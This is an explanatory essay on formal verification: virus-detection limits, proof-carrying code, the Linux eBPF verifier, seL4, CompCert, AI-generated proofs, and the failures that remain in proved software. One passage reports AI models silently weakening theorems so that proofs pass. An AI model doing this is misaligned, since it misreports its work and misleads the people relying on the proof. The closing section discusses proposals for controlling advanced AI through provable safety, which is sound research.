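Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no procedure can read programs and correctly separate the viruses from everything else. Suppose somebody had written a perfect detector called `is_virus`. An attacker could then write this:

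```
def contrary_virus():
    if not is_virus(own_text):
        infect_other_programs()
```

If the detector reports that the program is a virus, the program does nothing, so it isn't one. If the detector reports that the program is harmless, it infects other programs. The pump program that ran a verifier on itself used the same trick.

A real detector that always answers yes or no gets this program wrong. It either raises a false alarm about a harmless program or misses a virus.

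Cohen also considered watching what programs do instead of reading them, but legitimate programs sometimes do what viruses do. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether this is an attack depends on the source code the compiler is given, so the detector would have to read and judge that code, which is the original problem.

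### What malware detection accepts instead

Any one virus may be easy to catch. In Cohen's example, a virus marks its files with the first line 1234567, and a short program refuses to run any file that starts this way. The attacker responds by changing the line to 123456. A virus can also insert random harmless instructions into each copy of itself, and no algorithm can determine in general whether two such versions are equivalent. 3OHA also describes a result showing that some viruses are undetectable, meaning that their copies can vary so much that no algorithm recognises all of them without making errors.

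Cohen proposed tolerating mistakes in both directions. A detector could flag many harmless programs and miss some viruses, as long as it caught many others. For example, it could report activity that is rare in normal use once that activity passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more viruses but interrupts more legitimate work, and an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Cohen expected viruses and defences to keep evolving in response to each other, with no clear winner.

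A detector like this lets a program run unless it recognises a threat, whereas the hospital runs only what it has certified. According to Cohen (1984), a system can potentially be protected from viruses only if it shares nothing, restricts both what users share and how far it can travel, or cannot perform general computation. He thought only restricted sharing was of practical interest. Most people want to exchange programs and have computers that can run them.

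### Making the author supply the proof

Finding proofs for strangers' code is a lot of work for a host that runs only certified programs. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) proposed giving this work to the program's author. The host publishes a safety policy, and the author sends each program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host works out from the program's text what needs proving, then checks that the proof establishes it. It doesn't have to trust the author or consult anybody else. If somebody alters the program on the way, the proof will usually fail the check, and if it passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

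*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example that shows why checking is so much easier than searching. A program writes two records into an 800-byte block of memory. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is at most 800. The second starts where the first ended and may use at most the remaining 800 − u bytes. The policy forbids writing past the end of the block. The proof, with some technical steps left out, runs as follows.

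1. Suppose the second record could end past byte 800, so that u + (800 − u) > 800.
2. By arithmetic, u + (800 − u) = 800.
3. Substituting line 2 into line 1 gives 800 > 800.
4. This is false, so the second record can never end past byte 800.

To check line 3, a proof checker looks up lines 1 and 2, makes the substitution and compares the result with what the author wrote. It checks every line this way, without having to search for the next step, and rejects the proof if a line doesn't follow. Since the proof has finitely many lines and each takes a limited amount of work, the checker always either accepts or rejects it. The question "Is this text a valid proof that this program is safe?" is therefore decidable, although "Is this program safe?" is not.

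The author's search for a proof has no such limit. It may go on forever if the program is unsafe, and even a safe program may have no proof from the chosen axioms. The author also cannot always calculate how long the shortest proof might be. If that were possible, a computer could decide whether any program is provably safe by trying every text up to that length, but that question is also undecidable.

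In early trials with packet filters, which are small programs that select network traffic, checking a proof took one to three milliseconds. Some safe programs still have no proof, as we would expect from Rice's theorem, but their authors now have to deal with that instead of the host.

### How Linux screens outside code

Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, has for years let users add their own programs to its core, the kernel, through a system called eBPF. These programs handle tasks such as networking and security. A mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so Linux checks each program with the eBPF verifier before adding it.

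*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists what the verifier is meant to ensure. A program may use only the memory available to it, and must treat each piece of data as the right type. It must give back any lock or memory it takes from the kernel, avoid errors such as dividing by zero, keep within a small working area and eventually finish. A program can meet all these requirements without doing its job. *Heimdall* (2026), which presents a tool for translating eBPF programs into the language Rust, describes nine classes of bug that the verifier lets through. In 115 programs, the tool found 137 places where the code called a kernel function without checking whether the call had worked.

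The verifier follows every path through a program using abstract interpretation, the method behind the Airbus proofs. It tracks a range of possible values for each variable but not how the variables relate to one another, so it rejects the program with the two records. It calculates that the second record starts between byte 0 and byte 800 and is up to 800 bytes long, and concludes that the record might end at byte 1,600.

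Such rejections are common enough to shape how people write eBPF programs. Jia and colleagues collected 72 changes that developers of three popular projects had made to satisfy the verifier, and confirmed that the original program had been safe in every case. In 27 of them, the program was too large or complicated for the verifier's limits, and developers had to split or simplify it. One caching system needed only two programs, but its developers had to write seven. Sometimes the compiler causes the rejection. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct program that adds one to a number, which the verifier rejects with a message about invalid memory access because the compiler translated it without its usual optimisations.

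*bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to the kernel's developers, adds proof-carrying code to this screen. When the verifier cannot establish that a step is safe, it sends the user a precise statement of what needs proving. These statements concern numbers with a fixed number of bits, so the search for a proof is finite, but it can take a great deal of computation. The user's computer runs the search, using a program of more than 500,000 lines that the kernel doesn't have to trust. The kernel needs only a checker of about 5,000 lines.

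With this addition, Linux could accept 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took under about three seconds to check. Even a short program can need a long proof. One program of nine instructions needed a proof of 715 steps, while the full proof about the two records takes 33.

### Flaws in the screen itself

Cai and colleagues set out to verify the checker from Sun's proposal and found 13 bugs in it. In some places it accepted the user's conclusion without checking it. One of its rules for comparing products was correct for ordinary whole numbers but wrong for numbers with a fixed number of bits, which can wrap around. With 8 bits, for instance, 64 × 2 comes out as −128. Anything can be proved from a single false equation, so the researchers could forge a certificate that the checker would accept for any program.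 Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. It gives the same results as the old checker on 1,588 real program files, and it rejects the forgeries. Keel still depends on the eBPF verifier to state correctly what needs proving.

The eBPF verifier has flaws of its own. Debian's *CVE-2026-72111* describes one that could make the verifier treat a value as exactly known when the running program received a different value. The verifier's checks then did not cover the value the program received. OSV's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10. Linux developers have since fixed it.

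Rejecting a safe program can also do harm. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) studies a fault that affected the kernel for more than three years. Suppose a variable always equals 15, and some code runs only if it is 10 or less. That code can never run, but the verifier sometimes analysed it anyway, arrived at a range whose minimum was above its maximum, and then discarded its information about the variable. As a result, it could mistake harmless programs for dangerous ones. In one case, after a machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid networking programs and an entire cluster of computers lost its connections. The hospital could treat a rejection as the safe outcome because it had time to rewrite the program, but the operators of a running network don't have that time.

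Linux no longer relies on this screen to stop attackers. Jia and colleagues report that eBPF has in practice dropped support for users without administrator rights, and that its safety model covers programming errors rather than malicious attacks. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* rates another flaw in the verifier as moderate because only the administrator can load eBPF programs on Red Hat's version of Linux. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to screen a whole civilization's code, since researchers have studied the verifier closely for years and the properties it checks are far simpler than "does not harm people". Keel is more encouraging, but it covers only one component.

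Some researchers would rely less on screening. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023), Jia and colleagues argue that the verifier has become a liability, partly because developers get around its limits by adding unsafe kernel functions that it doesn't examine. They propose replacing it with a safe programming language and run-time checks. In *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (2025), Sun and Su use run-time enforcement to limit the damage from the verifier's mistakes. Their prototype slows programs by 1.2% on average.

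### Certifying everything a society runs

The Linux kernel can refuse an eBPF program because every such program has to be loaded through the kernel. A civilization has billions of computers, and most of their owners can run whatever they like. To run only certified programs, it would have to fit every sufficiently powerful computer with a proof checker that the owner could not remove. Chip makers would have to build the checker in, and inspectors would have to watch for factories that left it out. Older machines would need replacing or guarding. The rules would also have to cover interpreters, since a certified interpreter can run an uncertified program supplied as data. The interpreter's certificate would have to limit what any such program could do to the outside world.

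How intrusive this supervision becomes depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous program needs. If it needs a large data centre, an authority could license and inspect those sites, which are expensive and hard to hide. If a laptop is enough, the authority has to supervise laptops. Faster chips and more efficient software would tend to let smaller machines run dangerous programs.

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers what a society would have to do if a widely available technology became this dangerous. He suggests that at some level of technological development civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have little ability to prevent crimes before they happen, no effective global government exists, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use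 a destructive technology if they could. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay on his proposals, quotes his threshold for devastation: an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

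Bostrom thinks stabilising such a world would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He imagines an extreme version in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and computers analyse the recordings as they come in. Proof-carrying code could make policing software less intrusive, because a checker needs only the program and its proof, not the user's identity, purpose or data. That works for people who use approved machines, but to catch people who build or hide unapproved ones, the authorities would still need something closer to the surveillance Bostrom describes.

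Such powers are also dangerous. Whoever writes the safety policy decides what everyone else may compute, and a proof checker would apply a policy against political dissent as reliably as one against overdoses. If the enforcement system became abusive and permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, accepts that Bostrom's scenario is possible but doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. If he is right about the trend, universal certification would greatly restrict freedom to prevent something unlikely.

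### Defences that tolerate unsafe programs

A civilization could instead accept that some unsafe programs will run and try to limit what they can damage. Cloud companies run strangers' code every day, and they isolate each customer's programs from those of other customers. They commonly use containers, which separate programs that share a kernel. Virtual machines provide stronger isolation, giving each customer what looks like a separate computer.

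Isolation also depends on software that may have flaws. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities have been published since the start of 2026. It also reports that researchers warn containers are no longer a safe boundary and recommend small virtual machines instead. But in October 2026, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, a researcher showed that a program inside a virtual machine could reach the computer hosting it. Developers added a fix to the main version of Linux that month, though some distributions were slow to pass it on.

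Several imperfect layers are better than one, because an attacker has to get through all of them. Cohen recommended that users adopt different defences, so that any one virus could harm only part of a system. After each attack, engineers can repair the flaw that allowed it. Societies have lived with undetected viruses in this way for over forty years.

This approach relies on learning from failures, which Ord rules out for existential risks. It would not protect a civilization from a single AI system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

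A civilization might therefore tolerate mistakes in most systems and demand proofs only for the few powerful enough to do irreversible harm. Rice's theorem rules out a general method of identifying those few by what they would do, but regulators could go by something measurable, such as the computing power a system uses. They would then face the same choice as the designers of virus detectors, because a low threshold would burden many harmless systems and a high one might miss a small system that turned out to be dangerous.

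## How much real software has been proved correct?

Only a tiny share of the world's software has been proved correct. The best-known examples are an operating-system kernel and a compiler, each of which took a small team years. In 2026, AI systems wrote long proofs about software in days, although people still had to make sure the proofs were about the right thing.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that does only the most basic jobs and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Australian researchers finished proving it correct in 2009.

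Their specification describes what each kernel operation should do without saying how. They wrote it in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Rocq (a program for writing and checking proofs). They then proved that the kernel's C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. So if the hardware and the rest of the trusted base work correctly, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, whatever other programs ask of it.

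The researchers used an intermediate version of the kernel, more detailed than the specification but simpler than the C code. They proved that if the specification and the intermediate version start in matching states and carry out the same operation, they end in matching states. They then proved the same of the intermediate version and the C code. Because this holds for every operation, the C code keeps matching the specification however long the kernel runs.

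Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that stay true after every operation. In the pump example, the invariant was that the smoothed sensor reading stays between 0 and 100. One invariant of seL4 is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which required showing that every kernel operation preserves them.

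The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to *Proof Statistics*, a summary by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle. It left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. The proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of it spent on general tools and libraries, and the whole project took about 25. The group thought it could repeat the project in less than 10. It found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and early use and 144 while working on the proof.

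When code changes, its proof may also need updating. When the team added a simple new operation, adjusting the proof took less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Such repairs are a burden for a civilization that never stops changing its software. But Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that they had kept the proof current through almost a decade of changes, which nobody else had done for a proof of this size.

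### CompCert and other verified components

A proof about a program's source code is of little use if the compiler mistranslates that code. The hospital could prove that its pump program caps every dose, and a faulty compiler could still drop the cap from the machine code. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the behaviour of the source program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a blog post by a developer of another verified compiler, reports that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Those lines include most of the compiler itself, so we can't compare them directly with seL4's 200,000 lines of proof.

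Researchers have also verified other operating system components. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists CertiKOS, a kernel built in layers, and FSCQ, a file system that provably recovers from crashes. It also mentions SeKVM, a reduced version of the software that runs virtual machines on Linux, with a proof that it protects each virtual machine's memory. None of these is a complete operating system.

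### Why nearly everything else is unproved

Kleppmann (2025) calculates in the blog post *Prediction* that seL4 needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for each line of C. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year for landmark projects between 2008 and 2022, about six times seL4's rate.

The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, much of it for controlling particular devices. Verifying it would take about 16,000 person-years at the median rate and 92,000 at seL4's. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Three hundred people working on nothing else would need between 50 and 300 years, and the code would change completely in the meantime. These estimates are probably optimistic, because Linux, unlike seL4, wasn't designed with a proof in mind.

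For most software, a proof would therefore cost more than the bugs it would prevent. Kleppmann adds that the cost of bugs often falls on users rather than developers.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models make mistakes, but mistakes matter less in proofs than in most other work, because the model can try again whenever the proof checker rejects a step. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the proof's author, because the checker verifies the proof itself.

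*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a February 2026 attempt to use Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to prove one stage of CertiRocq correct. CertiRocq is a verified compiler for functional programming languages, and this stage names every intermediate result, so that 2 × weight + 1 becomes "let a be 2 × weight, then add 1 to a". The author had once tried to prove the stage correct but gave up because it would take too long. This time the author told Claude to adapt an existing proof about a similar stage.

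The model planned the proof, wrote it, ran the checker and corrected its errors, sometimes for hours without supervision. It finished the 7,800-line proof in about 96 hours. The author wrote none of the lines, but chose what to work on next and explained the reasoning in plain English when the model got stuck. The author had spent several months writing the earlier proof by hand. That proof gave the model a detailed pattern to follow, so the test shows less about how well the model would do on a new kind of proof.

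He and colleagues ran a larger and more systematic test. They trained small language models on most of the seL4 proof and tested them on theorems held back from training. A model generates many possible next steps, and Isabelle tries each one. Other tools discard any step that leads to a statement with a counterexample, and the search continues from the most promising of the rest. If the search fails, a conventional automatic prover makes a last attempt.

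The system proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for the conventional prover alone. Most of those it proved were easy, and their human proofs make up only 36.2% of the lines in the test set. It proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. He and colleagues estimate that the system would save experts about 80% of their effort, but this average gives a one-line proof as much weight as a hundred-line one.

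The test also left out much of the original work. The seL4 team had to discover which invariants it needed, whereas the AI system received each theorem already stated. But He and colleagues chose small models to save money, so their results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

### What developers report about their own tools

Most other results come from organizations with an interest in the tools they describe. Theorem Labs, a startup, had AI models translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook on programming and logic from Rocq into Lean, another proof assistant. The models also had to prove each translation equivalent to the original. They completed 1,237 (97%) without human help. Six of the remaining 39 were too hard for the models and blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest.

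Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years and claims a speed-up of more than 350 times. This estimate is doubtful. It applies the median of 2,558 lines per person-year to 215,000 lines of proof and arrives at about 2.5 years, but 215,000 divided by 2,558 is 84. The median also counts lines of verified code, not lines of proof, and the 15 hours exclude the time people spent building the system that set and graded the tasks. These problems don't affect the result that the models did 97% of the work alone, but that work consisted of textbook exercises, and the models received the earlier translations that each statement relied on. They never succeeded when they had to handle more than nine of these translations at once.

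*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a nearly autonomous system from GitHub's research group, in which AI agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems about the code in Lean. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot software. The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because an agent that chooses its own theorems can choose easy ones.

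The French AI company Mistral tested a similar system on 57 code repositories. The system infers what the programmer intended, states this as a property and tries to prove either the property or its negation. According to i-SCOOP, it flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, five of them previously unreported. In many of the other 36 cases, the system had presumably inferred the wrong intention.

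Some of this work covers widely used software. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, says Microsoft is verifying parts of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, using a tool that translates its engineers' original Rust code into Lean. Lean FRO's *About* adds that Microsoft Research published a report on this work in July 2026. A larger project to verify the protocol and code of the messaging app Signal began that spring. Lean FRO also acknowledges that generating the statements to prove from a program and its specification has not yet scaled well to large programs.

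### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody needed. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Suppose the hospital asks for a proof that its pump never gives more than 100 milligrams, and the model proves this only for patients who weigh at most 50 kilograms. The checker would accept the proof, but because the pump gives two milligrams per kilogram, the weaker theorem would be true even if the programmer had forgotten to cap the dose.

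The hospital can prevent this by writing the theorem itself and rejecting proofs of anything else. Similarly, Theorem Labs' software generated each theorem from the textbook, and its grader checked that the models had proved exactly that theorem without adding assumptions.

Someone must still choose a theorem that covers enough of what the software should do. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes how Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, provided the data is smaller than a gigabyte. A later version removes this limit. But a program that "compressed" every file by leaving it unchanged could satisfy the same theorem. The library's ordinary tests, which the translation also passed, would catch such a program.

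About 61% of the models' errors that He and colleagues analysed came from steps that cited facts, methods or constants that didn't exist. The checker rejects these steps, so they only waste time.

### Will verification become ordinary practice?

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering in the foreseeable future. He expected AI to make proofs much cheaper, and he thought people would want proofs for AI-written code so that they wouldn't have to review it themselves. He suspected the main obstacle would soon be persuading engineers that verification had become practical.

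The results since then support him on cost, but there is less evidence that ordinary software will also be proved correct. The successes mostly concern compilers, cryptography and compression, where experts can say precisely what a correct result is. Few companies have such a description of their payroll system, and writing one means settling many questions its users have never agreed on. Kleppmann concedes that specifications will become the hard part, though he thinks they are far easier to write than proofs and that AI can help. Cheaper proofs also do little to change a developer's incentives when its users suffer the harm from bugs.

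The tools are not ready for everyone either. Tweag (2026) describes a trial by an experienced Rocq user who wrote both the program and its proofs in Rocq, because no mature system existed for writing code in one language and proofs in another. Specialists are doing the verification work on Microsoft's Rust code, which Lean FRO would presumably cite as a counterexample. Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, who used AI agents to produce thousands of lines of verified code, call their report anecdotal.

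AI is also making unproved software cheaper. De Moura notes that Anthropic used AI agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile Linux, but nobody has proved the compiler correct. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) argues that the ability to check software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. The share of software with a proof could therefore fall even as the number of proofs grows.

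So far, effort has limited verification much more than undecidability has. He and colleagues built their test from seL4 theorems that people had already proved, so most of the system's failures were probably failures to find a proof that existed. In one of the three sets of theorems, about a tenth of the failures seem to have involved unprovable statements, which had typically lost an assumption when the researchers extracted them. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* likewise attributes the limited use of proof assistants to the scarcity and expense of people who can use them well. This record is biased toward projects that engineers expected to be able to finish, so it doesn't show that every useful program has a manageable proof. But it gives little reason to think that Rice's theorem has kept most software unproved.

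## What can still fail in software that has been proved correct?

A proof about a program assumes that many other things work, including the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system and the processor. If any part of this trusted base fails, the program can misbehave even though its proof contains no mistake. The program can also misbehave if it was proved against the wrong specification. Researchers have searched verified programs for both kinds of failure, and most of the bugs they found were just outside the proved part.

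### The lean-zip test

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how, in April 2026, a programmer used an AI agent to look for bugs in lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that Claude had written in Lean and partly proved correct. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early.

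The agent, also Claude, relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on a huge number of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote another 48 test files based on known faults in the original zlib. After 105,823,818 runs it had found two bugs, neither in the proved code, which never read or wrote outside its own memory.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime requested a block of 24 + n bytes. Most computers hold such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came out as 23, and the runtime set aside only 23 bytes for data of that supposed size. A 156-byte ZIP file could cause this by giving a false size for its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 until it was fixed. According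 to Lean's release notes (2026), a new version on 14 April fixed it, and a program that requests an impossible amount of memory now gets an error.

The other bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which used the size written in the file without checking it against the file's real size. A tiny file that claimed to hold several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. No theorem covered the archive reader, but the programmer's account of the set-up calls everything the agent received "purely the verified code". Even somebody testing the limits of a proof can lose track of which code it covers.

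The proofs only partly explain the good result. Lean-zip's main theorem covers data its own compressor produced, but the fuzzers mostly supplied damaged or malicious files. Much of the protection against those files comes from Lean itself, which prevents ordinary code from reading past the end of an array.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Two older studies found a similar pattern in larger systems. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) presented Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Writing programs with only one correct answer was difficult because the C standard lists 191 kinds of error after which a program may do anything.

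Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, both very widely used. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert, the compiler with a proof, did much better but still had bugs. Six of its mistranslations came from the front end, which reads the programmer's text and was unverified at the time. One of them involved the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the result should always be "true", but CompCert's translation gave "false".

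Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description left out this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that the real processor doesn't have, and its proof would still hold. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, caught the error.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler they tested, but none in that part of CompCert, where its proofs apply. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations.

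Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one breaks. The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in verification tools. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers agree on what the data is.

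Many of the shim bugs were ordinary mistakes. Verdi, for example, deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Another Verdi bug is more awkward for defenders of verification because it crashed code generated from a proved function. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the function ran out of memory for nested calls. It would have returned the correct list with enough memory, but the proof did not consider how much it needed.

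One of the specification bugs would alarm the hospital. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a pump that receives the same order twice should give only one dose. IronFleet's code detected repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the detection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug.

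For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But they give a good reason to expect proved code to fail less often. A mistake survives in proved code only if the specification or the verifier also has a flaw that hides that particular mistake.

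*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint last revised in June, lists 13 vulnerabilities in the partly verified cryptographic library libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unproved code, including one that made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some messages. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. One specification contained a wrong constant, and another defined multiplication incorrectly. A verifier can't detect such specification errors because it doesn't check the specification against the published standard it is supposed to express.

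In February, before that revision, Bhargavan (2026), one of libcrux's developers, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. He also describes an older library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of code from a verified original and add 1,800 unverified lines. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the unverified lines.

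### Hardware that leaks secrets

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several assumptions about hardware. A network card can often write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or badly controlled card could overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that this doesn't happen. The proof that the kernel keeps each program's secrets from the others also assumes that the mathematical model of the hardware includes every route by which information can travel. The developers comment, "We know this not to be the case."

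The most important missing route is timing. A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than the main one. Suppose the hospital's records program and a visitor's game take turns on the same processor. If the records program fills a cache, it displaces the game's data, and the game runs slightly slower on its next turn. By timing itself, the game can obtain some information about what the records program was doing without touching its memory. The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, used effects of this kind.

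*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the original seL4 proofs could not rule out timing leaks because their method does not represent time. The proofs do rule out leaks through the memory and registers that the kernel tracks.

*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an attempt to stop programs from leaking information through caches. The operating system must either give each program its own part of a cache or clear the cache whenever it switches programs. Clearing takes longer when the cache is fuller, which would itself leak information, so the system must then wait until a fixed time before it starts the next program. The larger caches can be divided between programs, but the smallest must be cleared. The Intel-type and Arm processors that the group tested had no instruction for clearing some of these, so some leaks could not be closed on those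 machines.

The group and its partners in Zürich have since built the missing features into an experimental processor. They are now working on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks if the hardware provides these features. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an earlier stage of this work, which relies on a version of seL4 that gives each group of programs fixed turns of fixed length. The proof will be of limited use to the hospital until it can buy processors with these features.

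### Hardware that makes mistakes

A proof also assumes that memory keeps what a program stores there. The seL4 project acknowledges that its proofs no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory. For example, a computer may store the pump's limit of 100 milligrams as 01100100. If the first digit flips, the limit becomes 228 milligrams, and the pump can then give overdoses even though it follows its proved program exactly.

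Memory errors are fairly common. In a study published in 2009, Bianca Schroeder and colleagues followed most of Google's servers for about two and a half years. Each year about a third of the machines had at least one memory error. Nearly all of these did no harm, because the servers stored extra bits that let them detect and correct small errors. About 1.3% of machines a year had an error too large to correct. Cheaper computers usually lack this protection. Errors can also be deliberate. Researchers showed in 2014 that a program can flip bits in many memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring locations.

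Processors also sometimes miscalculate. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in 2021 that a few processor cores per several thousand machines occasionally gave wrong answers without warning. One core consistently made the same mistake when encrypting data. Any other core that decrypted the data produced gibberish, but decrypting it on the faulty core cancelled the mistake and restored the original, so a test run only on that core would always have passed.

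Engineers have good defences against random faults. Aircraft, for example, use several computers that check one another, because a random fault is unlikely to affect two of them in the same way. The checking helps less if all the computers contain the same design error, or if somebody attacks them all at once.

### Why nobody can yet specify "does not harm people"

"Does not corrupt memory" is a demanding requirement, but we can state it exactly. The operating system gives a program certain blocks of memory, and at every step the program may read or write only addresses inside those blocks. Every term in that definition refers to something inside the computer that the designers have already defined.

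"Does not harm people" refers to things outside the computer. To turn it into a specification, somebody would have to say which changes to a person count as harm. Surgery injures a patient for a later benefit, and a true diagnosis can cause great distress. We could count an action as harmful if it leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, but a proof would then need a precise account of what would otherwise have happened. People also disagree about how to weigh one person's harm against another's benefit. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* similarly argues that specifications for programs that monitor AI systems for safety express values as well as logic. It adds that a formal, public specification at least lets people see the chosen values.

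The specification would also have to cover other people's machines. Suppose the pump sends an ordinary message to a database in another hospital, and the message triggers an unknown bug that deletes patient records. To prove that the pump never causes this kind of damage, an engineer would need to know the bugs of every system the pump might contact. Proving that a program resists attack is much easier than proving that it never causes a failure in another system.

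Even with purely technical software, people can expect behavior that nobody has proved. Programmers who use the seL4 kernel read a manual that explains in English what each operation does. Sison points out that nobody has proved that the kernel's formal specification guarantees everything described in the manual. For instance, one operation makes a program wait until another program sends it a signal. The kernel may handle any number of unrelated requests in the meantime, and a proof has to show that none of them disturbs what the waiting program relies on. Sison's group has nearly finished proofs of this kind for a few cases.

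### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want proofs to cover a program's effects as well as the program itself. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that humanity can control advanced AI only by building systems that provably meet human requirements. They would use powerful AI to search for programs and proofs, and simple checkers to control what may run. Their plan extends proof-carrying code to hardware. A chip might work only while it has proof that its owner is following certain rules, and its casing might destroy the cryptographic keys inside if anybody opened it. They also hope that AI will extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program that is easier to verify.

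David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead put an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable effect.

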